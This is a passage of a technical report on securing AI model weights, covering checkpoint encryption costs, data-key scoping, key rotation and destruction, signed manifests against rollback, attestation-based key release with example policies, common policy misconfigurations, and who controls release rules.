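*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a maximum encryption speed of about 13.9 GB per second for one processor core using AES-256-GCM. At that speed, one core would encrypt the 12 TB checkpoint in 14 minutes, and a hundred cores would take about nine seconds if memory and storage could keep up.

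Very small chunks waste much of this speed. Asad and Grunseid measured the encrypted link between a processor and a GPU, where each transfer takes a fixed 3 to 6 microseconds to set up. The link carried 0.13 GB/s in 4 KB transfers, 7.2 GB/s in 1 MB transfers and 9.6 GB/s in 64 MB transfers. Setup times won't be exactly the same for a program that encrypts files in memory, but these results also suggest using chunks of at least a megabyte.

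Zhu and colleagues tested file encryption and found that their prototype spent far more time copying data than encrypting it. Encrypting a 300 MiB tensor took 0.046 seconds, a rate of nearly 7 GB per second. Saving the tensor took 0.21 seconds longer with encryption than without, and an extra copy in memory accounted for 78 per cent of the increase. Across six models, encryption made saving about 60 per cent slower.

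Loading was affected more. In vLLM, a common inference program, the largest model took 112 seconds to load instead of 8. Zhu and colleagues report an average slowdown of about eight times, but the six pairs of timings in their table average nearer thirteen. Their test machine kept its files on an ordinary hard disk, which could not read 61 GB in 8 seconds, so the unencrypted files were presumably already in memory. With slower storage, the relative difference would be smaller. Once loaded, the models ran at practically the same speed as without encryption.

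These results come from an unoptimised prototype tested on models of at most 32 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about a checkpoint from a thousand machines. Memory still seems worth measuring as well as time, because the prototype needed about 50% more memory to save a file and up to three times as much to load one.

A GPU could also do the encryption, which would keep plaintext off the main processor, as the SL5 draft proposes. *Technical Options* roughly estimates 75 operations per byte on an NVIDIA H100. A 12 TB checkpoint would therefore take about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations, which a thousand such chips could probably do in less than a second.

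### How many files one data key should cover

A run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 checkpoints, or 26 petabytes. The owner has to decide how many checkpoints to encrypt with one data key.

| One data key for each | Data keys for the run | What one leaked data key opens | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, across all its runs | At most 1 | Every version under that key | Well past the 2⁻³² data limit |
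| Run | 1 | All 2,160 checkpoints | Past the same limit after about 530 checkpoints |
| Checkpoint | 2,160 | One checkpoint | One KMS request for each checkpoint that a program loads |
| File, with 1,000 files per checkpoint | 2.16 million | A thousandth of a checkpoint | Up to 1,000 KMS requests for each load |

A separate data key for each checkpoint is a good default. It needs few key requests, which matters most when thousands of machines restart together, and a program that has legitimately received the key for one checkpoint cannot decrypt the others. The cryptographic risk is also low. Günther's formula for many keys puts it at about 2⁻³⁸ for 1,000 checkpoints, compared with 2⁻³⁰ if one key encrypts them all. The formula assumes nonces that combine a non-repeating part with a random part for each key. An owner who wants a key for every file can derive these keys from the checkpoint's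 data key, as AWS does, and still make only one request.

The scope of the wrapping key is a separate choice that mainly determines who can read what. A KMS normally attaches its policy to the wrapping key, so two sets of checkpoints with different permitted readers need two wrapping keys. If the pretraining team's raw checkpoints and the approved production model share a wrapping key, any policy that lets the team read its checkpoints will also let it read the production model. However, each additional wrapping key adds a policy to write and review.

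One wrapping key can encrypt a very large number of data keys. AWS KMS accepts at most 4 KB of data per encryption request, which is more than enough for a 32-byte key. It derives a new encryption key for each request, so, according to AWS, a customer can make well over 2³² requests.

### Changing keys and destroying them

Key rotation means replacing a key after a set time or after an incident. With two layers of keys, the owner can often rotate the wrapping key without re-encrypting the weights. The KMS unwraps each data key internally and wraps it under the new wrapping key, which changes a few dozen bytes per checkpoint. Full re-encryption requires reading, decrypting, encrypting and writing all 26 petabytes. A storage system that moves 100 GB per second would need three days to read them and three more to write them.

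Rewrapping is enough for a scheduled change, or when the owner moves to a new KMS and the old key has not leaked. It is not enough in two other cases:

- If a data key has leaked, the thief can open the file whatever key wraps it. The owner has to re-encrypt the file with a new data key and delete every old copy.
- If the wrapping key itself has leaked, the thief can unwrap any data key whose wrapped form they have copied, perhaps from an old backup. The owner has to re-encrypt every file under that wrapping key.

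Neither remedy helps if the thief already has both the file and a way to decrypt it. Owners should also check what automatic rotation does in their KMS. Many services use the new key only for new encryption requests and keep the old one to decrypt existing files, so a checkpoint from last year stays under last year's key until someone rewraps its data key.

Destroying a key can serve as deletion. If nobody can recover the key, every copy encrypted with it becomes unreadable, even on a lost backup tape. This would be a quick way to deal with the forgotten copies in an inventory, provided they were all encrypted.

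The wrapped data key is usually stored beside the checkpoint file, so every backup of the file contains it too. Deleting one copy of the wrapped key leaves the others usable as long as the KMS can still unwrap them. To make a checkpoint unreadable everywhere, the owner has to destroy the wrapping key, which also makes everything else encrypted under that key unreadable. An owner who expects to delete a run's intermediate checkpoints as a group should therefore give them their own wrapping key and keep the final model under a different one. Alternatively, the owner can store the wrapped data keys only in a central database, but if the database is lost, the models can no longer be decrypted.

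Before relying on the deletion, the owner should check that no running program still holds the data key and that no backup of the KMS or HSM contains the wrapping key. Cloud services commonly wait days or weeks before destroying a key, to protect against mistakes and malicious insiders. The weights remain recoverable during that time.

### Detecting a swapped or outdated checkpoint

An AES-GCM tag shows that whoever encrypted a chunk had the data key. Every program that can decrypt the weights has that key, so a compromised inference server could produce an altered checkpoint with valid tags. A digital signature lets readers detect the alteration. The training system signs the checkpoint with a private key that no reader has, and readers check the signature with the matching public key.

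The signature should cover a manifest, a short file that lists the model's name, the training step, and the encrypted files with their hashes. In Zhu and colleagues' format, the signed header serves as the manifest. It includes every tensor's name and tag, so swapping two tensors invalidates the signature.

Zhu and colleagues' loader uses the header of the file it is checking to find the public key for this check. An attacker who replaces the whole file could point the header to their own key, and the signature would be valid. A loader should therefore accept signatures only from keys on a list it already has. The header also contains the release policy for the key broker to enforce, and an old copy of the file keeps its old policy and valid signature. To tighten the policy after a theft, the owner needs a broker that also applies a current policy of its own.

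A model's signatures and tags stay valid after a newer version appears, so someone with write access to storage can roll the model back by replacing the current version with an earlier one. The earlier version might lack the training that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. To detect a rollback, the loader needs a record of the current version that is stored outside the storage system. The owner could keep that record in the release policy or in a database that only a few people can change. The record should allow approved exceptions, because engineers sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint when training goes wrong.

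With AES-GCM, someone who can choose two keys can construct one encrypted message that passes the tag check under both and decrypts to different contents under each. To prevent this, AWS's library adds a key commitment, a stored value that ties the message to a single key. A signed hash of the plaintext weights would give a loader similar protection.

### Stealing encrypted weights to decrypt them later

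A thief may copy encrypted weights and keep them until they can be decrypted, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The wrapping key might leak in a few years, or a large quantum computer might break the algorithms that protect it. The owner cannot re-encrypt a stolen copy, so the copy keeps the protection it had when it was stolen.

Trying every key is infeasible against AES-256 and very expensive against AES-128. Günther estimates that 2⁸⁰ AES operations could cost less than $1 million in 2025, which would give an attacker a 2⁻⁴⁸ chance of finding a particular 128-bit key. The SL5 draft's attacker, with a budget of $1 billion, could perform about a thousand times as many operations, for a chance of 2⁻³⁸. If the attacker needs only one of a million keys, the chance rises to at most 2⁻¹⁸, or about one in 260,000. With 256-bit keys, these chances are negligible, and the extra computation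 is small because AES-256 runs 14 rounds of scrambling and AES-128 runs 10. In theory, a quantum computer could search 256-bit keys in about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still out of reach.

Public-key encryption is much more exposed than symmetric encryption, because a large enough quantum computer could break the RSA and elliptic-curve methods still in common use. One place to look for these methods is the wrapped data key in storage. If the KMS wraps data keys with AES-256, a quantum computer would be little help to a thief. But in Red Hat's design, the model's owner releases a private key that opens the container image, which suggests that a public key protects the data key inside the package. If that public key uses RSA or elliptic curves, anyone who copies the package today could open it later by breaking that one key.

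The other place is the network, because the key broker's reply to an approved program also relies on a public key. An attacker who records that reply and copies the encrypted weights can decrypt both once they can break the public-key encryption. Wrapping the stored key with AES does not prevent this.

ML-KEM, a key-establishment method that NIST standardised in August 2024, replaces both. Cryptographers expect it to withstand quantum computers, but cautious designers combine it with an elliptic-curve method so that an attacker has to break both. Rewrapping stored data keys under ML-KEM is quick, but it protects only copies that nobody has stolen yet, so it is worth adopting ML-KEM before the first large checkpoint goes into storage.

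Signatures are less urgent because an attacker gains nothing by collecting them now. A forged signature is useful only if a loader still trusts the old method when the attack happens. The Ed25519 signatures in Zhu and colleagues' format would need replacing before quantum computers can forge them, and the owner would then have to re-sign any old checkpoints still in use.

How much this matters depends on how long the weights stay sensitive. A model's commercial value may fall within a few years as better models appear, but instructions for making a weapon would be as dangerous in fifteen years as they are now.

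## Releasing a key only to an attested workload

A program that loads encrypted weights must request the data key over a network that others may control. With attestation, the key service relies on hardware-signed evidence of what the machine has loaded. A password stored on the machine would not identify the program, because anyone with cluster root could copy it and use it elsewhere. The attestation exchange takes several messages, and omitting any of them leaves it vulnerable to attack.

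### What the owner and the operator prepare

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of its deployment documentation, divides the preparation between a model provider and a platform operator. The provider builds and signs the virtual machine image, encrypts the model, writes the release policy and loads the keys into its own KMS. The operator configures the firmware, the host operating system and the GPU's confidential mode, then launches the machine.

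NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* places every component that can read plaintext weights, user prompts, responses or intermediate results inside the attested machine. A monitoring tool that inspects the model's memory would therefore have to be part of the approved image.

The provider also needs reference values for the policy. When a machine with measured boot starts, each stage records a hash of the next component before running it. The record accumulates as

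*Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(componentᵢ))*

where *H* is a hash function, ‖ joins two values and *M₀* is a fixed starting value. A malicious component that loads late cannot erase its own entry, because it would have to find an input that brings the hash back to the approved value. The provider runs the same calculation on its own image and puts the result in the policy. The measurement covers only what the machine loaded, so it stays the same if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the running program.

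The image should contain no secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could easily extract a secret by reverse-engineering the image. They recommend a generic loader that receives the encrypted model at run time, so one image can serve many models and rarely needs to change. This also keeps the list of reference values short.

### The exchange, message by message

Suppose the attacker is an administrator of the host who can read and alter every message. Each step blocks something this person could otherwise do.

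1. The operator launches the virtual machine, and the processor measures its initial contents and isolates its memory. The attacker could launch a modified image that copies the weights to disk, but that image would produce a different measurement.
2. The verifier sends the program a challenge, which it will accept only once and only for a short time. The attacker therefore cannot save evidence from a properly configured machine and present it after loading older, vulnerable firmware.
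3. The program generates a one-time key pair and asks the processor for signed evidence that covers both the public key and the challenge. If the attacker substitutes another public key, the signature no longer matches.
4. The program collects evidence from every GPU for the same challenge. Without this step, the weights could end up on a GPU whose confidential mode is off, where the host could read them.
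5. The verifier traces the signatures back to the chip makers' root certificates, checks that nobody has revoked the certificates, and compares the measurements with the reference values. The attacker could write software that imitates a TEE, but cannot sign its evidence without a genuine chip's key.
6. The broker confirms the verifier's result and the requester's identity, then applies the policy for the particular key. A program approved for one model cannot use its approval to obtain the key for another.
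7. The broker encrypts the data key with the program's public key. An attacker who forwards another machine's valid evidence gets a reply that only that machine can open.
8. The program recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and checks their authentication tags, all in protected memory. The attacker can still copy the file and the network traffic, but both are encrypted.

The evidence has to cover both the challenge and the public key. Intel TDX leaves 64 bytes in its evidence for the program's own data, which is too few for an RSA public key, so a program normally inserts a hash such as *D = H(challenge ‖ public key)*. The verifier recomputes *D* from the challenge it sent and the public key it received. If *D* covered only the challenge, an attacker could forward genuine evidence with their own public key, and the broker would encrypt the data key for the attacker.

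A copied message is useless without the one-time private key, so the challenge matters when that key has leaked, perhaps through a flaw in the approved program. Without a challenge, a thief with the key could keep presenting the old evidence and collecting data keys, even after the owner had repaired the machine.

A shared challenge shows that the processor's evidence and the GPU's evidence are both recent, but an attacker could forward the challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere and return its answer. The approved program should therefore set up an encrypted connection to the GPU it is about to use and confirm that the GPU at the other end signed the evidence. The verifier relies on the program to do this, which is another reason for the policy to specify the program's measurement.

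### The NIST demonstration on Intel TDX

Bartock and colleagues built a demonstration of most of this exchange that readers can rebuild from published scripts. They created a small Azure virtual machine with Intel TDX and encrypted a linear regression model that estimates diabetes risk from eight values, including age and blood glucose. Their script obtains the key, decrypts the model, runs it on one sample patient and then clears it from memory. The model classifies the patient as high risk.

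In its reply, the broker can encrypt the data key with a temporary AES key, then encrypt the AES key with the program's RSA public key. An attacker could record this reply now and decrypt it later if a quantum computer capable of breaking RSA is built, an attack known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

The broker and the KMS each apply their own policy. If different teams manage the two services, a mistake in one policy would not necessarily release the key. This protection depends on what the KMS checks, but the draft includes only the broker's policy. If the KMS only confirms that a request comes from the broker, it would also release the key to a compromised broker. To provide an independent check, the KMS would have to verify the attestation evidence itself.

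The demonstration does not test that separation. Its sample settings put the KMS at the broker's local address, and the printed run uses the address the draft gives for a broker on the same virtual machine as the workload. The run shows that the messages work together, but with this setup, compromising one machine would defeat both policies.

Several other shortcuts would be dangerous in a real installation:

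- The broker's policy has no measurement. Its only requirement is Intel TDX, so on the printed conditions an attacker's own program in a TDX virtual machine would also qualify.
- The text says that the policy requires an up-to-date trusted computing base (TCB), which is the hardware and firmware on which a TEE's security depends. The printed policy sets that requirement to "false".
- At startup, the program uses the broker's administrator password from its settings file to create the release policy. Anyone who took over the program could rewrite the rule that is supposed to restrict it.
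- The program skips the check of the broker's TLS certificate, because the demonstration uses a self-signed one. (TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections and identifies the server.) An attacker on the network could impersonate the broker and collect the administrator password.
- The machine has no GPU, so the demonstration says nothing about the evidence that a large model needs.

Bartock and colleagues say that in production an administrator would encrypt the model and set up the policy before uploading anything. They don't explain the missing measurement or the TCB setting. The document is an initial draft whose comment period ended in July 2026, so NIST may correct both. For now, it is useful for understanding the order of the messages, but its settings are not good ones to copy.

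### A release policy in readable form

A stricter policy for an inference server with eight GPUs might look like this. The names and values are invented.

```
Release the data key for model A, version 7, only if ALL of these hold:

platform      Intel TDX, with a valid and unrevoked certificate chain
measurement   7c1e... (loader 3.2)
              a90b... (loader 3.1, accepted until 1 November)
firmware      processor firmware up to date, or at most 14 days behind
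debug         off
gpu           8 GPUs, each with confidential mode on, developer mode off,
              and firmware and driver on the approved list
challenge     issued for this request, unused, under 60 seconds old
recipient     public key matches the hash in the signed evidence

Otherwise refuse, and log the condition that failed.
```

The platform condition excludes software that imitates a TEE, as well as genuine TEEs of other makes, for which the owner has no reference values. An owner who also wants to use AMD servers should write separate conditions for them, because AMD's evidence has different fields and a loose rule covering both platforms may check neither properly.

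The measurement condition limits the key to particular software. Without it, the policy would accept any program on suitable hardware, as in the NIST demonstration. The owner still has to review the loader's code before adding its measurement to the list. The policy accepts two versions so that the operator can replace servers gradually. The older version expires on a set date, so nobody has to remember to remove it.

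The firmware condition matters because researchers regularly find flaws in TEEs, which manufacturers fix with updates. Old firmware can leave a known flaw in the isolation even if the approved program has not changed. Under a strict rule, though, every server without a newly published update fails its next key request, so a routine restart becomes an outage. The 14-day allowance gives the operator time to install updates, but it also gives an attacker up to 14 days to use a published flaw. For the most sensitive models, the owner might choose the strict rule and accept the outages.

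Debug mode is a developer setting that lets someone outside the TEE inspect the program inside it. The hardware's attestation evidence shows whether debug mode is on, so the key-release policy can reject TEEs that have it enabled. Pattern Labs and Anthropic reason that if a TEE in debug mode can decrypt the weights, someone can probably decrypt them outside the TEE as well.

The GPU condition has to cover every GPU because a large model is spread across all of them. If seven GPUs are in confidential mode and one is not, the host may be able to read an eighth of the weights. NVIDIA's hardware also has a developer mode that allows debugging while keeping parts of the confidential setup running, so a policy that checks only whether confidential features are present could release the key to a GPU in that mode. The approved list of firmware and drivers serves the same purpose for the GPU as the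 measurement and firmware conditions do for the processor.

The challenge and recipient conditions protect against replayed evidence and substituted keys. Many attestation products perform these checks automatically, but an owner should confirm this with a test. The last line makes the broker refuse by default, for example if the verifier is unreachable or a field is missing from the evidence.

### Release conditions in the large clouds

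An owner can write similar conditions in a cloud provider's own key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this the most convenient option, because some of these services can check, without additional software, that a request comes from a TEE. The three largest providers each implement this check differently.

| Service | What the workload presents | Where the owner writes the condition | What the workload receives |
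|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS with Nitro Enclaves | An attestation document signed by AWS's hardware | The policy on the wrapping key, which can list approved image hashes | The data key, encrypted for the public key in the document |
| Azure Key Vault with secure key release | A token from an attestation service | A release policy attached to an exportable key | The Key Vault key itself, encrypted for the workload |
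| Google Cloud KMS with Confidential Space | A token from Google's attestation service | The rules that exchange the token for permission to use the key | The data key, which Cloud KMS unwraps for the permitted workload |

With AWS and Google, the wrapping key stays inside the provider's service and the workload gets one data key at a time. With Azure's secure key release, the key that leaves the vault may be a wrapping key, and a flaw in the approved program would then expose every data key it wraps. An owner who uses this feature should give each model its own Key Vault key, so that one faulty program cannot decrypt the other models.

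A release condition on the virtual machine does not by itself verify the state of an attached GPU. Providers change these products often, so the owner should check the current documentation for whether a release condition can refer to GPU evidence. If it cannot, the approved program can verify the GPU before requesting the key. The provider then checks the program's measurement, which covers the code that checks the GPU. This works if that code stops after a failed check, which the owner's reviewers have to confirm.

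The alternative is to run a separate broker and verifier that evaluate both kinds of evidence, as in NVIDIA's flow. This also suits an owner who does not trust the cloud provider, which has physical and network access to its own KMS and could bypass the policy. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attestation documents are hard to validate correctly. If a custom verifier checks the signature incorrectly, an attacker can replace the approved program with a malicious one and still pass verification.

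### Accelerators that cannot attest

The exchange requires a GPU that can isolate its memory and sign evidence. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to use such a chip. In one, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the host's CPU passes on encrypted data it cannot read. In the other, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for a second TEE on the accelerator. The first design requires trusting less software, but the key service has to evaluate the accelerator's own evidence.

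For an accelerator that supports neither, the owner can attach it to a TEE on the processor and use hardware rules so that only the TEE can access the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that this is not fully secure, because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design for this situation. Most of an inference server consists of code that engineers change often, such as the code that schedules requests. Anthropic leaves all of it outside the trusted part and moves the sensitive work into a small program, the loader, in a separate virtual machine. The loader does two jobs:

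- It accepts encrypted data, decrypts it and sends it to the accelerator.
- It runs computations on the accelerator and returns encrypted results.

The rest of the server sends work to the loader as it would to an accelerator, but never receives the weights or the decryption keys. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. A trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that records each stage of the boot process, supplies the attestation, and a key server releases the keys only after checking it.

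The small loader makes the release policy easier to maintain because the owner approves a new measurement only when the loader changes. If the measured image included the whole inference server, the owner would have to approve a new measurement and retire the old one after every scheduler change. The measurement does not cover programs that run on the accelerator. A signed program that encoded the weights in its output would still be allowed to run, so protecting the weights also depends on who can sign programs.

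The design gives less protection than a full TEE against the host's administrator. Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that the features for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so it relied on its compute providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines. The loader protects the weights from a compromised inference server, but someone who controls the hypervisor could read the loader's memory. A TPM attestation does not prevent this, because it shows what the machine booted, not whether the hypervisor is reading its memory.

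Anthropic presented the design as early research and gave no performance figures. It also suggested that the loader could later enforce other rules, such as a limit on outgoing bandwidth or a requirement that a safety classifier sign each request. Since every computation on the weights passes through the loader, it would be a good place to enforce the output limits in RAND's higher levels.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

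A model provider sometimes has to send its weights to a customer that insists on running the model on its own machines, which the customer also administers. The contract may forbid copying, but the provider has no technical means of enforcing that once the weights leave its data centre. Opaque, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026 as an open format for this case. It is still a developer preview.

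In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, Opaque's chief platform officer, describes a manifest that identifies the weights and contains a release policy. The policy includes the approved measurements of the serving software and the evidence that the hardware must supply. The model's builder and the custodian, who operates the key-release service, both sign the manifest. It can also link to OpenSSF Model Signing, a separate signing scheme, to connect the weights to a record of where they came from.

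The release follows the exchange already described. The broker issues a single-use challenge, checks the evidence from the processor and, if the policy requires it, from the GPU, and encrypts the key for the workload's one-time public key. Two further rules deal with weaknesses of ordinary key release:

- The broker has its own record of which manifest to accept. A requester cannot bring an older, looser manifest and rely on its valid signatures. This closes the gap that Zhu and colleagues' file format leaves for old copies.
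- The workload has to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it fails to renew, it must stop serving and erase the key.

Renewal partly addresses the objection that a key service cannot take back a key. The provider can decline to renew, and an approved program will then shut down. This works only if the program follows the rule and the customer cannot slow or turn back the clock it uses. Siddique adds that a change of state in the reference software does not establish that a production system has erased the key from memory.

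The published tests mostly cover the key-release logic. Siddique ran the public example with version 0.28.2 of the software development kit, and it released a placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused a changed one with the message "measurement not in accepted_measurements". All 91 cases in the test suite also passed, but the suite uses synthetic certificates and does not verify GPU signatures. The example also uses synthetic evidence. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the example runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, so it provides no isolation.

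Opaque also says that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This would be stronger evidence, but it is the company's own account. Opaque reports that two independent builds of the kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Reproducible builds help others confirm that they have the same software, but they do not test its security. Like every attestation scheme, the format fails if an attacker extracts a chip's signing key.

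An approved program may also have a legitimate way to export the weights. Siddique points out that attestation doesn't disable that function, so the provider has to review the serving software for it. This matters more when the customer runs the machines, because the customer can call any function that the approved program offers.

### Failures that cause no error

Most mistakes in a release policy go unnoticed because the model still loads. A policy that refuses everyone causes an outage within minutes, but one that accepts too much causes no visible failure. To find these mistakes, the owner has to check the configuration and logs and send requests that the service should refuse.

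Policies usually come to allow debug mode during development, when an engineer turns on debugging to see why the loader crashes and relaxes the rule to get the key. On AWS's Nitro Enclaves, a program in debug mode reports all-zero measurements. If the engineer adds that value to the approved list, every debug-mode enclave matches it, whatever program it runs. Unlike most other mistakes, this one is easy to spot in a policy review because the approved value is all zeros.

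A broker accepts stale evidence when it trusts a verifier's token for too long. In the passport model, the workload gets a token from the verifier and takes it to the broker. In the background-check model, the workload gives its evidence to the broker, which checks it with the verifier directly. The NIST draft uses both names for its demonstration, but the sequence it lists follows the passport model and includes no challenge from the broker. In the passport model, the broker has to check the token's age itself. If a token is valid for eight hours, the machine could load weaker firmware in the first minute and still collect keys until the token expires.

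An outdated image on the approved list is harder to catch because all the evidence is genuine. Suppose the owner finds a flaw in loader 3.1 that lets a user read its memory, releases loader 3.2, and adds the new measurement to the policy but leaves the old one there. An administrator who saved the 3.1 image can start it on fully patched hardware with debugging off and answer a fresh challenge. The broker releases the data key, and the administrator uses the flaw to read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

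Each approved image adds risk, because a flaw in any of them could expose the key. An owner who approves a new image every two weeks and removes none will have 26 approved images after a year. Giving each measurement an end date limits this risk, but the owner should remove an image's measurement the day a serious flaw is discovered in it. Servers still running that image will then fail to restart, so the owner has to choose between an outage and a known vulnerability. Removing the measurement also doesn't revoke keys the image has already received. If someone may have exploited the flaw, the owner should treat those keys as leaked and re-encrypt the weights.

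A rule that admits a caller without attestation makes the other conditions irrelevant, because many policy languages grant access when any one rule allows it. Such a rule might be a leftover permission for a backup job or an emergency account, or a broad rule that lets administrators use every key. Some policy languages, including AWS's, also have conditions that pass when the field they check is missing. Using one for the measurement would let in a request that has no attestation document. Permission to edit the policy should also be limited, because anyone who can add a rule that skips attestation can decrypt the weights.

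| Failure | Where it shows | Request that the service should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Debug mode accepted | An all-zero measurement in the policy, or a debug flag in the release log | The approved program, started in debug mode |
| Stale evidence accepted | Two releases in the log with the same challenge or token | A valid request from an hour ago, sent again |
| Outdated image approved | A release to a version that no server should be running | A retired image on patched hardware |
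| Caller without attestation | A release or decryption in the log with no measurement | A decryption request from an administrator's ordinary account |
| Unchecked TLS certificate | Usually nothing in the broker's log, because the impostor receives the traffic | A connection to a fake broker, which the loader should refuse |

These tests are worth repeating after every policy change, on the machines that will run the model. Synthetic evidence can show that the broker compares values correctly, but not that the processor reports debug mode or that the GPU signs its real state. The refusal should also give the expected reason. If the retired image fails only because its certificate has expired, the test doesn't show whether its measurement is still on the list.

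## Controlling who can change the release rule

Anyone who can edit a release policy can remove its conditions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker on AWS could take over one of the model owner's administrator accounts, find the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and look up which KMS key protects them. With one edit to that key's policy, the attacker could gain permission to decrypt and have the KMS unwrap the data key through its ordinary interface, without breaking a TEE or forging attestation evidence.

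Changing the release rule takes a single request, which AWS's *Change a key policy* calls PutKeyPolicy. When a customer creates a key, AWS rejects the request if the creator would be unable to change the key's policy later. This check keeps customers from locking themselves out, but it also means that every new key normally has someone who can rewrite its rule.

PutKeyPolicy works only on keys in the caller's own AWS account. If the owner keeps the wrapping keys in an account that nobody on the cluster team can enter, an attacker who takes over the cluster's account cannot edit the policy from there. Anyone who administers all of the company's accounts could probably still reach the keys.

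### Three routes to the same key

An attacker can get the key service to accept their own program without changing the policy, by adding a reference value or signing an image.

| Route | What the attacker does | Who can usually do it | What the key service logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the policy | Grants their own account permission, or deletes a condition | KMS administrators | A policy change, then a release |
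| Approve a reference value | Adds their own program's measurement to the approved list | Whoever maintains the verifier or broker | An ordinary release to an approved program |
| Sign an image | Signs their own program, if the policy accepts any image with the owner's signature | Release engineers and the build system | An ordinary release to an approved program |

Companies often guard these routes unequally. A policy edit might need a senior manager's approval, while any engineer on the loader team can change the configuration file that lists the measurements. An attacker would choose the file, so all three routes need equally strict approval.

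NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides these powers by adding a third party, the key-release authority, alongside the model provider and the platform operator. The authority controls the reference values, the verifier's policy and the KMS configuration, and by default has no administrator rights on the hosts.

This division stops a person with cluster root from approving their own program. However, it gives the key-release authority two of the three routes, and NVIDIA says the design does not protect against a compromised administrator at that authority or a malicious image from the model provider. The same authority audits the releases, so a dishonest administrator could loosen the rule and control the record of the change. NVIDIA lists the release policy under both the model provider and the key-release authority, so the parties should agree in writing on who may edit it. Whoever may edit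 the policy also needs to be subject to further controls.

### Where the key service runs

The location of the KMS determines whose administrators the owner has to trust. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places.

| Place | Advantages | Difficulties | Who can still get around the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's KMS | Least engineering; some services check attestation themselves | The provider has physical and network access to the service | The provider, and anyone who takes over the owner's cloud account |
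| The owner's own KMS, on a separate machine | A stolen cloud account no longer gives access to the policy | The owner must protect the keys, secure an external connection and validate attestation correctly | The administrators of that machine |
| A KMS inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected hardware, and there is no external connection to secure | Some TEEs have no lasting storage or no repeatable source of secret random numbers | Whoever can approve a new version of the KMS |

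If the owner runs its own KMS, an attacker can't edit the policy through the cloud account. But somebody still administers the KMS, and an attacker who takes over that person's laptop can edit the policy there, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic go too far in writing that this setup eliminates the risk of policy edits by an attacker. It does reduce the risk if fewer people administer the KMS than the cloud account and if they work on separate machines. A small company with little experience of running such a service might do better with the provider's KMS.

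Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 benchmarks as effectively requiring a KMS inside the TEE. One way to build it is to keep the keys in the encrypted memory of a TEE that never shuts down. A power failure would then destroy the keys, so the owner would need several copies of the KMS that attest to one another and share the keys. At every software update, the old version has to apply a rule that determines whether the new version gets the keys. That rule is itself a release rule, and whoever can satisfy it can get the keys.

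Microsoft offers an option that falls between the provider's KMS and the owner's. According to Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*, the customer keeps a wrapping key on their own hardware, and Azure's service forwards requests to it and returns the result. The customer can disconnect the hardware at any time, which stops all cryptographic operations that depend on it. The wrapping key never enters Microsoft's infrastructure, but the unwrapped data keys apparently do, because Azure's service passes them back. An owner who distrusts the provider would therefore gain a way to stop further use of the wrapping key and a separate log, but the data keys already in use would not be secret from the provider.

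### Keeping the service offline, or its rule frozen

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS "cold", meaning offline except when the inference service has to decrypt the weights. This works well for a model that rarely starts. If researchers open an archived checkpoint for an hour four times a year, the KMS is online for 4 of 8,760 hours. A production cluster is a poor fit because its servers restart too often. If 500 servers each restarted once a month, the KMS would receive about 17 requests a day at unpredictable times, and if the owner automated the connection, the KMS would effectively always be online. An owner with both kinds of model could run a separate KMS for each.

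An attacker may also change the policy of a cold KMS during one connection and use the change during the next. Before each connection, the operators should compare the policy with a signed copy that they keep elsewhere.

Another option is to leave the KMS online and freeze its rule. Microsoft's *az keyvault key*, the manual for Azure's command-line tool, lists an "immutable" option for new keys, and according to Microsoft's *KeyReleasePolicy interface*, nobody can change a release policy once it carries that mark. This closes the policy-editing route for that key, but has two costs:

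- The owner cannot add a new loader version. They have to create a new key with a new policy, and a program that satisfies the old policy has to unwrap the data keys so that the owner can wrap them again under the new key.
- The owner cannot remove a flawed loader version either. If someone finds a serious flaw in an approved image, the only quick remedy is to disable the key, which also stops every legitimate server from loading the model.

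A frozen policy that accepts any image with a valid signature avoids both problems, but its security then depends entirely on the signing key. Freezing applies only to the release policy, so the owner should also check that no account has permission to decrypt with the key inside the vault.

### Requiring several people to approve

Under multi-party control, no single person can make a sensitive change. The people who hold the votes or the pieces of a key are called custodians. Four techniques are called multi-party control, and they protect against different attackers.

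| Technique | What enforces the quorum | Where the whole key exists |
|---|---|---|
| Approval workflow | Software that counts votes | In the KMS, all the time |
| HSM quorum | The HSM, which checks signed approvals | In the HSM, all the time |
| Shamir secret sharing | Mathematics, until custodians combine their shares | On the machine that combines them |
| Threshold cryptography | Mathematics, each time anyone uses the key | Nowhere, if the custodians also generated it jointly |

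An approval workflow is the easiest option to adopt. AWS (2026) announced in April that customers of its payment cryptography service can require a team to approve the import of a root certificate, even if the requester already has permission. An AWS approval team has 3 to 20 members, at least two of whom must approve. Other operations that can be protected this way include several in AWS's backup service. Owners who want this protection for model weights should check whether the current list includes PutKeyPolicy, because requiring approval for backup operations doesn't stop the attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

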